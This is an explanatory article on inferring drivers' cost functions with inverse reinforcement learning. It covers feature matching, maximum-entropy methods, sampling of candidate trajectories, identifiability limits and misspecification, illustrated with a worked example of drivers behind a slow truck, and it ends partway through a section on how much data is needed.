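# Inferring a driver's cost function from human driving: how much data it takes, what it assumes and how it fares on unusual roads

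## How is a driver's cost function inferred from recorded driving?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what people were trying to achieve from recordings of their behaviour. Applied to driving, it produces a cost function, which is a rule that scores every possible way through a traffic situation, with lower scores being better. Most cost functions are a weighted sum of things drivers tend to dislike, such as delay, hard braking and closeness to other cars. IRL estimates the weights from the recordings. Engineers then use the function to predict what nearby drivers will do, or to plan an automated car's motion by searching for the path with the lowest score.

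Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is called "inverse" because it infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function (a cost function with the sign reversed) and looks for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. IRL is useful for driving because the reward is hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, listed some of what a highway driver balances: following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight liking for the middle lane, and not too many lane changes. They wrote that although both of them could drive, neither felt able to put numbers on those trade-offs with any confidence, and that in practice people adjusted the numbers by hand until the behaviour looked right.

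### States, actions and features

A state is a snapshot of the scene. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020), which covers highway driving, defines it as the positions, orientations and velocities of the driver's own car and the cars around it. An action is what the driver does next with speed and steering. A model of how the scene evolves predicts the next state from the present state and the action. For the driver's own car, most of that model is physics, but the modeler has to assume how the other cars react. In Huang and colleagues' model, each surrounding car repeats its recorded motion until the driver's car, or a car already reacting to it, comes too close in front. A standard car-following formula then takes over and makes the surrounding car brake.

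A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, here five seconds long in steps of a tenth of a second. A feature is a measured property of a trajectory. Huang and colleagues use a typical list: speed, forward and sideways acceleration, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), risk towards the car in front and the car behind, collision, and the amount of braking that the driver's move forces on others. Each is defined exactly. Risk towards the car in front, for example, is e^(−h), where h is the number of seconds the driver would take to reach that car's current position at the driver's present speed. The risk is 0.37 when h is 1 and 0.05 when h is 3. The feature value of a whole trajectory is the sum over its time steps, which Huang and colleagues divide by the largest value in the data so that features measured in different units are on a similar scale.

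The linear cost of a trajectory ξ with k features is then

C(ξ) = w₁f₁(ξ) + w₂f₂(ξ) + … + wₖfₖ(ξ)

Fitting changes only the weights w. The researchers choose the features and sometimes set some of the weights by hand. Huang and colleagues, for example, fixed the collision weight at a large penalty because the model was less accurate when they tried to learn that weight.

### Copying the action or inferring the aim

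Behaviour cloning learns from recorded driving more directly, without a cost function. It trains a model to take the same action the driver took in each recorded situation. The method is simple and works with large amounts of data, but it has a well-known weakness called covariate shift, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in their textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. A small error takes the car into a situation slightly different from those in the recordings, where the next error is likely to be larger, and the errors accumulate. People seldom drift towards the edge of their lane, so recordings contain few examples of how to come back from there.

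The textbook illustrates the alternative with a robot that has to cross a city quickly after watching an expert's routes. A policy (a rule that gives an action for every state) cloned from those routes learns to turn right at a particular intersection and may fail at one the expert never visited. IRL might instead infer that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, a preference that also applies to streets the expert never used. Abbeel and Ng call the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

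Much recent theory starts from the hope that a learned cost function will carry over to new environments. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is motivated by the case where demonstrations come from a closed test track but the car must drive on city streets. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) constructs an example in which a cloned policy behaves more or less meaninglessly when moved unchanged into a new environment. But to steer a car on a new road, a cost function also needs a planner and a model of that road, and errors in either will spoil the result. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) also warn in a survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, that rewards learned from traffic may not carry over to other road layouts or traffic densities.

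### Matching what the driver does on average

Abbeel and Ng begin with a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of states, actions and the probabilities of moving between states, but leave out the reward. They assume that the driver's true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights w\*. For any policy π, they define the feature expectations μ(π) as the average total of each feature when a car follows that policy, with later moments counting somewhat less than earlier ones. The average total reward of a policy is therefore w\*·μ(π), which multiplies each feature expectation by its weight and adds the results.

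This has a useful consequence. Suppose a learned policy has nearly the same feature expectations as the human driver, so that the distance between the two lists of averages is at most ε. Then for any weights w of length one or less,

|w·μ(learned) − w·μ(driver)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(learned) − μ(driver)‖ ≤ ε

The inequality holds for every such w, including the true w\*. A car that matches the driver's averages therefore does about as well as the driver by the driver's own standards, even if nobody learns what those standards are.

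To find a matching policy, Abbeel and Ng use a loop:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the human driver beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is smaller than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise use ordinary reinforcement learning to compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

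Each round finds the reward weights that give the human the largest advantage over the policies collected so far, then adds the policy that is optimal under those weights. When even the most favourable weights give the human almost no advantage, the collection is sufficient. Either a person then picks an acceptable policy from it, or the computer mixes the policies by choosing one at random, with set probabilities, at the start of each trip and following it for the whole trip. Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds, but said that it need not recover the true reward.

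The two researchers tested the method on a simulated highway. The car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than everything else on the road, so it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. It had five actions: steer to one of three lanes, or drive off the road on the left or on the right. Fifteen features described the situation, five for the car's lateral position and ten for the distance to the closest car in its lane. One of the researchers drove the simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately bad. For each style, the loop ran for 30 rounds and the researchers chose a policy by inspection.

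As far as one could tell by watching, the learned car reproduced the style in every case. The middle columns give roughly the share of driving time spent in collision. The weights are reward weights, so a positive number means that collisions are rewarded.

| Style | Demonstrator | Learned policy | Weight on collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.077 |
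| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.234 |
| Right lane nice: leave the road to avoid cars | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.106 |
| Right lane nasty: return to the road to hit cars | 0.060 | 0.057 | 0.108 |
| Middle lane: ignore all other cars | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.009 |

The last two demonstrators collided equally often, but one was aiming at other cars and the other was ignoring them. Their inferred weights differ by a factor of more than ten, in the right direction. An inferred cost is attractive because it can reveal differences in intent that a count of collisions would miss.

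This is still a modest test. The theory gives a guarantee only for the behaviour, not for the weights. The weights could not be checked against a true reward either, because the demonstrator was following a driving style rather than a formula. The learned car also drove on the same simulated highway as the demonstrator, so the experiment did not test whether the weights transfer to other roads.

### From the best trajectory to a probability for each

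The loop can stop without finding useful weights when people in the same situation act differently. Suppose 100 drivers come up behind a slow truck. Each can follow it (delay 1, closeness 0) or overtake (delay 0, closeness 1), and 70 overtake, so the observed averages are a delay of 0.3 and a closeness of 0.7. If the loop starts with a policy that always follows, the weights most favourable to the humans penalise delay and reward closeness, and the best policy for those weights always overtakes. The next round requires weights under which the human mixture beats both pure policies, but none exist, because an average of two scores cannot exceed both. The margin is zero and the loop stops. Overtaking with probability 0.7 now reproduces the observed behaviour exactly, but the final weights either treat delay and closeness as equally bad or are all zero. Gammelli and colleagues describe the same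 collapse as a general risk of this method when the expert is not perfectly consistent.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by giving up the idea of a single best trajectory. They objected that many different mixtures of policies match the same averages (and that many weights fit equally well), with nothing in the older method to choose between them. Their solution was to look at all probability distributions over trajectories that reproduce the observed averages, and to take the one with the highest entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so this choice adds no preference that the averages do not require. The result always has the same form. Written with costs, it is

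P(ξ) = exp(−C(ξ)) / Z

where Z, the normalising sum, is the total of exp(−C) over all the trajectories the driver could have taken, and makes the probabilities add up to one. Two trajectories with equal costs are equally likely. Each additional unit of cost divides a trajectory's probability by e, about 2.7.

The maximum-entropy model assigns probabilities to whole trajectories, whereas some earlier models assigned them to the choices at each junction. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which begin with the same choice. A junction-by-junction model gives the separate route a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third.

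Fitting means finding the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable, usually by maximising the log-likelihood, the sum of log P(ξ) over all demonstrations. In the reward notation of Ziebart and colleagues, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to each weight is the observed feature count minus the count expected under the model. For a cost weight the sign flips, so if people accept less delay than the model predicts, the weight on delay must rise. At the maximum, the observed and expected counts are equal, so the guarantee of Abbeel and Ng still holds. When each action has only one possible outcome, the log-likelihood has no local maxima below the global one where the search could get stuck.

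The truck shows all of this in miniature. Call the weight on delay a and the weight on closeness b. Following costs a, overtaking costs b, and

P(overtake) = exp(−b) / (exp(−a) + exp(−b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Start with equal weights. The model then expects half the drivers to overtake, so it predicts an average delay of 0.5 where the data show 0.3, and an average closeness of 0.5 where the data show 0.7. A full step along the slope raises a by 0.2 and lowers b by 0.2. With a − b now at 0.4, the predicted share of overtakers is 60 per cent. A second step brings the difference to 0.60 and the share to 65 per cent. The steps shrink as the prediction approaches 70 per cent, and they end where exp(a − b) = 70/30, so that

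a − b = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85

Drivers in this sample mind a unit of delay somewhat more than a unit of closeness. The 30 who followed are no longer a problem for the method, because their number determines the size of the preference. If 95 had overtaken, the difference would have been ln(19), or about 2.9.

That number depends on both how strongly people prefer overtaking and how consistently they act on that preference. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, represent consistency as a separate factor β, which multiplies the reward and grows without limit as drivers approach perfect optimisers. They then set β to 1, as is common, so the fitted weights absorb it. Large weights may therefore reflect strong preferences or consistent behaviour.

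### Sampling the alternatives

With two options, Z has two terms, but real driving offers far more options. Even a driver who could only speed up, slow down or hold steady, ten times a second for five seconds, would have 3^50 possible trajectories, or about 7 × 10^23. Ziebart and colleagues, who modelled the routes of taxi drivers, could avoid listing every path because a road network has a finite number of segments. Their algorithm works backwards from the destination and adds up the contributions segment by segment. The positions and speeds of a car and its neighbours, however, vary continuously, so the sum becomes an integral over all possible motions, which in general nobody can calculate exactly.

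Researchers get around this in several ways. One method assumes that each recorded trajectory is at least locally optimal and approximates the cost near it with a quadratic function, which gives the integral a known solution (the Laplace approximation). Another computes the single lowest-cost trajectory for the current weights and uses it in place of all the others. Both methods suit ordinary traffic poorly, because people drive imperfectly and often have two good options, as the driver behind the truck does.

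The third way is to generate a manageable set of candidate trajectories and replace the integral with a sum over them. Huang and colleagues justify this by suggesting that a driver imagines a few plans, anticipates the outcome of each, and picks one with a probability that depends on its score. Each of their candidates combines a target speed with a target lane. The speed can be up to 5 metres per second above or below the present speed, in steps of one, and the lane can be the present one or the one to its left or right, which makes at most 33 candidates. Smooth polynomial curves connect the present state to each target over five seconds, and a simulation plays out each trajectory among the surrounding cars to obtain its features. These features do not depend on the weights, so the computer calculates and stores them once. It then repeats only the faster steps of calculating the probabilities,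 comparing expected with observed features, and adjusting the weights. Fitting one driver's weights to 35 five-second stretches took about 18 minutes on a desktop processor.

Real drivers make many small, jerky movements that the candidate polynomial curves lack, so the recorded trajectories never resembled any candidate in jerk. Huang and colleagues therefore replaced each human trajectory with a smooth curve between the same start and end conditions, which means the fitted weights describe a smoothed version of the driving.

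Wu and colleagues compared the three approximations on recordings from American roundabouts. For cars driving freely, the paths predicted using sampling were on average 0.21 metres from the real ones, only slightly closer than those from the quadratic approximation (0.23 metres) and the single best trajectory (0.29 metres). For cars merging into traffic the advantage was clearer, with an average of 0.07 metres for sampling and 0.14 for each of the other two. The largest gain was in time, as sampling took 6 minutes on the free-driving data, compared with an hour for the quadratic approximation and 30 hours for the single best trajectory.

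What sampling introduces is a dependence on the list of candidates. Return to the truck, and suppose the program generates three nearly identical overtaking trajectories and only one that follows. The model now has three ways to overtake, each with a cost of b, and

P(overtake) = 3exp(−b) / (3exp(−b) + exp(−a))

Setting this to 0.7 gives a − b = ln(7/9), or about −0.25. The same 70 drivers now appear to mind closeness more than delay, although only the number of copies on the list has changed.

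Wu and colleagues guard against this by dividing the space of feature values into bins and resampling until each bin holds about the same number of candidates, which keeps near-duplicates from being counted several times. In their tests, the correction reduced the average error from 0.26 to 0.21 metres for free driving but made no useful difference for merging (0.067 metres without it, 0.072 with it). How much it helps presumably depends on how unevenly the original candidates were distributed.

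The 2020 method is still in use. *HAD-Gen* (2025), a system for generating varied traffic scenarios, learns a linear reward and approximates Z with a limited number of generated trajectories. *An Intention-driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-traffic Environment* (2025) fits features for efficiency, safety and comfort to predict how the car in the target lane will move before an automated vehicle pulls in. Morales and Ferreri (2026), in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, apply the method to small single-seat electric vehicles that travel indoors in pairs while the passengers talk. They recorded ten pairs of people for 409 minutes. At each sampled instant, their planner generates its usual candidate trajectories, and the one closest to what the person did over the next three seconds counts as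 the person's choice. People were nearly always cruising, and a fit without slow moments would not have penalised standing still, so they adjusted the sample by hand to take a quarter of its 900 instants from speeds below 0.6 metres per second.

A predictor uses the whole distribution that a fitted cost function gives over the candidates, while a planner normally picks the candidate with the lowest cost. With a − b at 0.85, the predicted share of drivers who overtake the truck is 70 per cent, but a planner with the same weights overtakes every time. A car that plans with a human cost function will therefore tend to behave more uniformly than the humans whose driving it was fitted to. In Morales and Ferreri's simulations, the planned vehicles kept a formation suited to conversation for 81 to 92 per cent of the time in a clear aisle, while the human pairs did so for 53 to 56 per cent. The people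 alternated between riding close together on a diagonal and riding wide apart abreast, whereas the planner kept to one arrangement.

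## Why must a form for the cost function be assumed, and which forms are used?

The choices of the drivers behind the slow truck determined only the difference a − b, which is about 0.85. Weights of 0.85 on delay and 0 on closeness give that difference and describe people who do not care how close they come to other cars. Weights of 2.85 and 2 give the same difference but describe people who care a great deal. Recording more drivers behind the same truck cannot show which pair is right, because both predict that 70 per cent will overtake.

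The fitting procedure returns an answer anyway. If both weights start at zero, each step raises a and lowers b by the same amount, ending near a = 0.42 and b = −0.42. A negative weight on closeness would mean that people enjoy being near other cars, but the recordings don't support that interpretation. It comes entirely from the starting point.

Suppose that drivers are also recorded behind a faster truck, and that following it causes only half a unit of delay. The weights 0.85 and 0 predict that 60 per cent of drivers overtake this truck, while 2.85 and 2 predict 36 per cent, so the new recordings could distinguish between the two pairs. But these predictions assume that half a unit of delay costs half as much as a whole unit. Without that assumption, the cost of half a unit is a new unknown. The new recordings could determine only that unknown, and a third truck would add another. With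 the assumption, two trucks are enough to determine both weights and predict how many drivers overtake a third. For example, if 36 per cent overtake the faster truck, the weights must be 2.85 and 2, and about 53 per cent should overtake a truck that causes three quarters of a unit of delay.

IRL needs an assumed form for the cost function because recordings contain information about the options drivers actually faced, and only the form lets IRL use that information to estimate the cost of other options.

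### What unlimited data leave open

A cost function is generally not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data could not single it out. For example, a cost of zero everywhere makes every way of driving equally good, so it fits any recording. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with observing as early as 1998 that the problem has no unique solution. Ng and Russell (2000) described all the rewards that fit a perfectly consistent agent, then picked the one that separates the agent's policy most clearly from the alternatives. Their rule gives a single answer by convention, without adding evidence about what the agent wants.

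The maximum-entropy model does rule out a zero cost for the truck, since equal costs would make half the drivers overtake. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly what it cannot rule out. The main item is potential shaping, which turns a reward R into

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

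Here s is the present state, a the action and s′ the next state. Φ can be any function of the state, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less each step counts than the one before. Suppose Φ is 10 in the left lane and 0 in the right, and there is no discounting. Moving left adds 10 to the reward and moving back subtracts 10, so a driver who overtakes and returns gains nothing overall from the added terms. With discounting, the added terms sum to −Φ of the starting state over an unlimited trip. That sum is the same whatever the driver does, so it never affects a choice.

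If an action can have several outcomes, reward can also be shifted between them without changing the driver's behavior, as long as the average stays the same. Unlimited data from a maximum-entropy driver would determine the reward except for shaping and this kind of redistribution. The same is true for a "Boltzmann-rational" driver, who picks each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the best total reward obtainable after it.

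A driver who never makes a mistake reveals less about the reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that such a driver's behaviour fits any reward that makes the same actions best in each state. Doubling every weight, for example, doesn't change a planner's choices, but in the maximum-entropy model it raises the predicted share of overtakers from 70 to 84 per cent. If a perfect driver never leaves the road, we learn only that leaving is unattractive, and the cost of being off the road could be almost anything.

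Cao and colleagues count how many reward values a policy leaves undetermined. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk unknown values, but a policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves n values free. In a small model with 1,000 states and five actions, even perfect knowledge of the driver's behaviour leaves 1,000 of the 5,000 unknowns free. The free values correspond to how good it is, in the long run, to be in each state. A recorded lane change might mean that the driver likes changing lanes or likes what comes afterwards, and the policy alone does not show which.

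Much of this ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same, because all the rewards that fit a maximum-entropy driver perfectly rank policies in the same order. But Skalse and colleagues proved that if the probabilities of moving between states change, a reward that fitted perfectly can have any average value for the affected actions. Their proof assumes that the reward can vary with the next state as well as with the current state and action.

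### How variety and a restricted form narrow the choice

Researchers can narrow down the reward function by observing the same preferences under different conditions. Cao and colleagues proved that two agents with the same reward are usually enough to determine it up to an added constant, provided that the agents discount the future differently or their actions have sufficiently different effects. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reduces this to checking whether a matrix built from the two environments has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) suggests asking a vehicle's operator to drive over several kinds of terrain, and proves that a small number of environments is enough if the researcher can choose them freely.

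Ordinary traffic recordings don't offer this freedom. They also rarely show how far ahead each driver looks, which the two-agent method assumes is known. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) examines a toy problem with two experts whose discount factors, which determine how far ahead they look, are unknown. Every guess at the factors led to exactly one reward (up to a constant) that reproduced the experts' behaviour, but about 40 per cent of those rewards did badly on new tasks. Cao and colleagues warn that even with the right discount factors, small errors in the estimated behaviour may cause large errors in the reward if the two environments are too similar.

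The other way to make the reward identifiable is to restrict its form. Cao and colleagues examined rewards that depend on the state but not on the action. If each action has one certain outcome, such a reward can be identified without a second environment exactly when chains of direct links connect every state to every other. Two states are directly linked if a driver could reach either of them in one step from the same state. The assumption can also be refuted, because many policies are inconsistent with every reward of this kind. It would be a strong assumption for driving, because the reward could not penalize hard braking itself unless the state included acceleration.

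### Preferences and mistakes

The argument so far assumes a rule for how people turn preferences into actions. Suppose instead that the 70 drivers who overtook the truck did so by mistake. The maximum-entropy formula with the consistency factor β gives a 70 per cent chance of overtaking this truck when β is 1 and a − b is 0.85, which describes people who prefer overtaking and usually act on it. It gives the same chance when β is −1 and a − b is −0.85, which describes people who prefer following and usually do the opposite of what they want. The two descriptions also give equal predictions for every other truck, so more varied recordings can't distinguish them.

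The second description is absurd, but the recordings alone cannot rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that a general preference for simple explanations is not enough to exclude it either. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) summarises their result: nobody can learn both a reward and a model of the person's behaviour from a single data set by looking for the simplest combination of the two. Researchers must therefore assume that drivers mostly do what they want to do, or find separate evidence about their errors.

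The proof still allows partial knowledge. Drivers clearly want to avoid crashes, and fixing the sign of one weight on that basis is enough to exclude a negative β. Milder errors are harder to exclude this way. A driver who follows closely may accept the risk or misjudge the distance, and either explanation can fit the same recording.

### The assumptions that driving studies make

Driving studies deal with these ambiguities by assuming a lot in advance. In the table, φ is the value of a feature at one moment, g is a model of the car's physics, and y is the motion of the other road users.

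| Assumption | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The cost is a weighted sum of chosen features | C(ξ) = Σᵢ wᵢfᵢ(ξ) | Leaves only a few weights to fit |
| Costs add up over time | fᵢ(ξ) = Σₜ φᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) | Allows a planner to build a trajectory step by step |
| All drivers have the same cost | one w for everybody | Pools the recordings |
| Drivers choose well, with random errors | P(ξ) = exp(−C(ξ)) / Z | Makes use of inconsistent choices |
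| The car obeys a known model | sₜ₊₁ = g(sₜ, aₜ) | Determines which alternatives the driver had |
| Other traffic repeats its recording or follows a prediction | recorded y, or y predicted for each ξ | Gives the gaps and collisions that each alternative would have led to |

Few studies adopt all six. For example, the 2020 highway model by Huang, Wu and Lv had separate weights for each driver. *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2020) objects that most traditional IRL methods cannot adequately capture how much human behaviour varies.

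A later planner for city streets shows what the assumptions look like in practice. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, generate 10 to 30 candidate trajectories of five seconds each, and give every candidate a cost based on seven features:

| Feature | Definition |
|---|---|
| Travel efficiency | average difference between speed and speed limit, as a share of the limit |
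| Acceleration | strongest acceleration or braking, divided by 5 m/s² |
| Jerk | largest jerk along the road, divided by 10 m/s³ |
| Lateral acceleration | largest sideways acceleration, divided by 5 m/s² |
| Headway | e^(−h²), where h is the shortest time gap to the car ahead, in seconds |
| Side distance | e^(−d²), where d is the smallest distance to a car alongside; 0 if there is none |
| Safety | number of time steps in which the car would overlap another road user |

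The last three depend on what other people do, so they are averages over several predicted futures, weighted by probability.

The cost is linear in the weights but not in measurements of the driving, such as the gap to the car in front. The researchers choose a curve for each feature, and fitting the weights can only scale that curve, not change its shape. In the 2020 highway model, the risk towards the car in front was e^(−h), where h is the gap in seconds, and here it is e^(−h²). The two formulas agree at a gap of one second, but at two seconds the older one gives 0.14 and the newer one 0.02. A driver with a two-second gap therefore still has a good reason to extend it under the older formula, but almost none under the newer one.

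The travel feature has a similar limitation. It gives the same value to driving 10 per cent below the speed limit as to driving 10 per cent above it, so no weight on this feature can represent a driver's preference for going slightly above the limit.

Acceleration and jerk depart from the second assumption in the first table because only their maximum over a trajectory counts. Braking at 1 m/s² for four seconds gives the same sum of absolute accelerations as braking at 4 m/s² for one second, but using the maximum makes the short, hard braking four times as costly. Passengers may well find the hard braking worse too. Using the maximum means that a planner can't add up the cost one step at a time, but this matters little for Huang and colleagues' planner, which compares complete trajectories.

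The way other traffic is modelled can also distort the weights. Suppose a driver merges into a small gap, expecting the car behind to make room, and it does. If the model instead keeps that car at its old speed, the merge looks like a near collision, and IRL gives too little weight to closeness. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict how other road users would respond to each candidate trajectory. Taking the planned trajectory into account made the predictions about 10 per cent more accurate. For unusual plans, however, the predicted cars sometimes fail to react and collide with the planner's car. Huang and colleagues accept this because the planner then avoids such plans. It may still affect the fitting, since the driver's rejection of a plan could be attributed to a false collision when the driver had another reason.

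### Learned weights against hand-tuned ones

People have a poor record of designing rewards, which is a reason not to have them choose the weights by hand, even though they already choose the features and their curves. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues devised eight simple sanity checks, applied them to reward functions from earlier work on reinforcement learning for driving, and found flaws in nearly all of those functions. These were complete rewards for training a driving policy, so the finding is as much a warning about choosing features by hand as about choosing weights.

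Huang and colleagues tested the effect of the weights alone by comparing three sets of weights while keeping the features, candidates and traffic predictions the same. An expert tuned one set by hand, and the other two were fitted, one with maximum-entropy IRL and one with a maximum-margin method related to the loop that Abbeel and Ng used. The data came from recorded traffic in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with 10,564 examples for fitting and 2,246 for testing. Both sets of learned weights led to choices significantly closer to the recorded driving than the hand-tuned weights did. The maximum-entropy weights were only marginally better than the maximum-margin ones.

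The learned weights did better than the hand-tuned ones, but the comparison favoured them because success was measured by similarity to recorded driving, which is what they were fitted to produce. An expert tuning weights by hand may care more about safety or comfort. Huang and colleagues also only compared each chosen plan with a recording and never let the planner drive, even in simulation. To exclude aggressive and unsafe driving, they took their demonstrations only from the vehicle labelled as the self-driving car in each scene. They describe this as human driving, but the weights represent at best one carefully selected kind of driver.

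In another experiment, Huang and colleagues replaced the predictions of other traffic with what the other road users actually did, and the planner still made errors. They attribute this to candidates too coarse to include everything a person might do and to a linear cost that cannot fully reflect how a person judges the options. The experiment does not separate these two causes, so we cannot tell from it how much of the error comes from the linear form alone.

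### What a wrong form costs

Abbeel and Ng put a limit on the damage from a missing feature. Write the true reward as w\*·φ(s) + ε(s), where ε(s) is the part that the chosen features cannot express. If the learned policy matches the driver's feature expectations, the first part is the same for both and only ε can make a difference. Its absolute value is never more than its largest value anywhere, written ‖ε‖∞. With discounting, the total over an unlimited trip is at most ‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ) in either direction, so

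loss ≤ 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ)

Abbeel and Ng state more briefly that the loss is at most on the order of the largest residual. This bound grows in proportion to the residual, which they call a "graceful degradation", but the constant can be large. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 200 times the largest residual. The bound also depends on the worst state, not the average one. If a cost function has no feature for schools, the residual ε may be zero on nearly every road but large outside a school gate, and its value at the gate then sets the bound. The actual loss can be much smaller, since a car spends little time there.

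The bound applies to the car's performance, not to the weights in the cost function, which a missing feature can easily distort. Suppose half of the 100 drivers met the truck on a straight road, where 90 per cent overtook, and half met it on a bend, where 50 per cent did. The overall share is still 70 per cent. A model with no feature for bends still gives a − b = 0.85, which matches the averages exactly, but the correct value is 2.2 on the straight road and 0 on the bend.

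The assumed model of the driver's errors can also be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how far real behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward goes wrong. If the model assumes a perfect driver, any departure can make the inferred reward wrong. With the Boltzmann model, the inferred reward still has the right optimal policies if the driver takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often, whatever the exact pattern of errors. The maximum-entropy model, in the later "causal" version that allows for uncertain outcomes, tolerates more departure than the perfect-driver model but less than the Boltzmann model. With either the Boltzmann or the maximum-entropy model, the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly even if β is wrong. This supports the common practice of setting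 β to 1, at least when the cost is used for planning and not for predicting probabilities.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of how states follow one another. Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that an arbitrarily small error in either can leave the inferred reward 0.5 away from the true one. On the scale they used, 0 means that two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 0.5 means that they have almost nothing in common. Two years earlier, they had presumed that a small error would do little harm.

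The reason is that potential shaping cancels only for one value of γ. Suppose the driver's γ is 0.99 and the researcher assumes 0.98, and let Φ be 1,000 in the left lane and 0 elsewhere. If the driver's true reward contains this shaping term, the term doesn't affect the driving. But under the researcher's γ, a hundredth of Φ fails to cancel, which adds a bonus of 10 for every step that ends in the left lane. If Φ is large enough, this bonus outweighs the rest of the reward.

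Driving studies usually get both the weighting of future moments and the transitions between states somewhat wrong. A model that adds up features over five seconds gives equal weight to every moment in that window and none to anything later. The transitions depend on other drivers, whose behavior can only be approximated by replaying or predicting it.

These are worst cases over all possible rewards, so they do not imply that a typical error is large, and an ordinary driving cost cannot include a hidden bonus of 1,000 for one lane. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the rewards might avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward is among those that remain. In the earlier paper, they give an extreme example: if only one transition between states carries any reward, assuming the wrong discount factor does not change which policies are best. They do not show that a weighted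 sum of typical driving features gives the same protection. It seems likely to help, because features such as headway and jerk can reproduce very few shaping terms, but that is a conjecture.

The list of alternatives can also introduce errors. Skalse and Abate report that Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) showed a wrong list can be catastrophic in some cases. In the planner by Huang and colleagues, the target speeds run from zero to the speed limit, and the candidate that ends closest to the recorded position counts as the driver's choice. A speeding driver would therefore appear in the data as driving at or near the limit, and the preference for speeding would be lost before the fitting began.

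### The case for few weights

A more flexible cost function would avoid some of these errors but bring back the ambiguity that the restrictions remove. Because the same seven weights apply in every situation, a model can learn them from far fewer demonstrations than if each situation had its own cost. The restriction need not reduce accuracy by much. Huang and colleagues compared their weighted sum with a neural network that scored the same candidates. The best of the three top-ranked plans ended 2.78 metres from the recorded position with the weighted sum and 2.91 metres with the network. One of the three was the closest match to the recording in 69.9 per cent of cases with the weighted sum and 68.6 per cent with the network.

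The simple form also makes a planner easier to control. The headway feature lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot add more than its weight to the total cost, even in a situation unlike any in the recordings. An engineer who finds a learned weight unreasonable can change it and know which part of the cost will change.

Huang and colleagues chose a linear cost mainly to keep it interpretable. Engineers can list what each feature contributed to see why the planner preferred one trajectory to another. The weights are less reliable as a description of what drivers want. Strong acceleration and high jerk often occur together, so a fit can raise one weight and lower the other with little effect on its predictions. Huang and colleagues also add a small penalty on large weights to prevent overfitting, and when several sets of weights fit the data equally well, this penalty determines which set is chosen.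 For the truck, it would favour values close to 0.42 and −0.42, including the one that implies the driver enjoys closeness.

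## How much driving data does it take?

Huang and colleagues fitted one highway driver's seven weights to 35 five-second stretches of driving, less than three minutes in all. Yet IRL has a reputation for needing a lot of data. In *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers*, Chandra, Wang and colleagues (2022) list this among its main limitations and give the example of a method that needs 32 million samples.

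The amount of data needed ranges from three minutes to 32 million samples because it depends mostly on how many separate quantities must be estimated from the recordings. It also depends on how much the recorded situations differ.

### The guarantee of 2004

Abbeel and Ng proved that their loop comes within ε of the driver's performance, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

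m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

Here k is the number of features and γ is the discount factor. The largest possible total reward is 1/(1 − γ), so ε(1 − γ) is the tolerated loss as a share of that maximum. With ten features, a tolerated loss of a tenth of the maximum and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives 2,000 × ln(400), or about 12,000 demonstrations.

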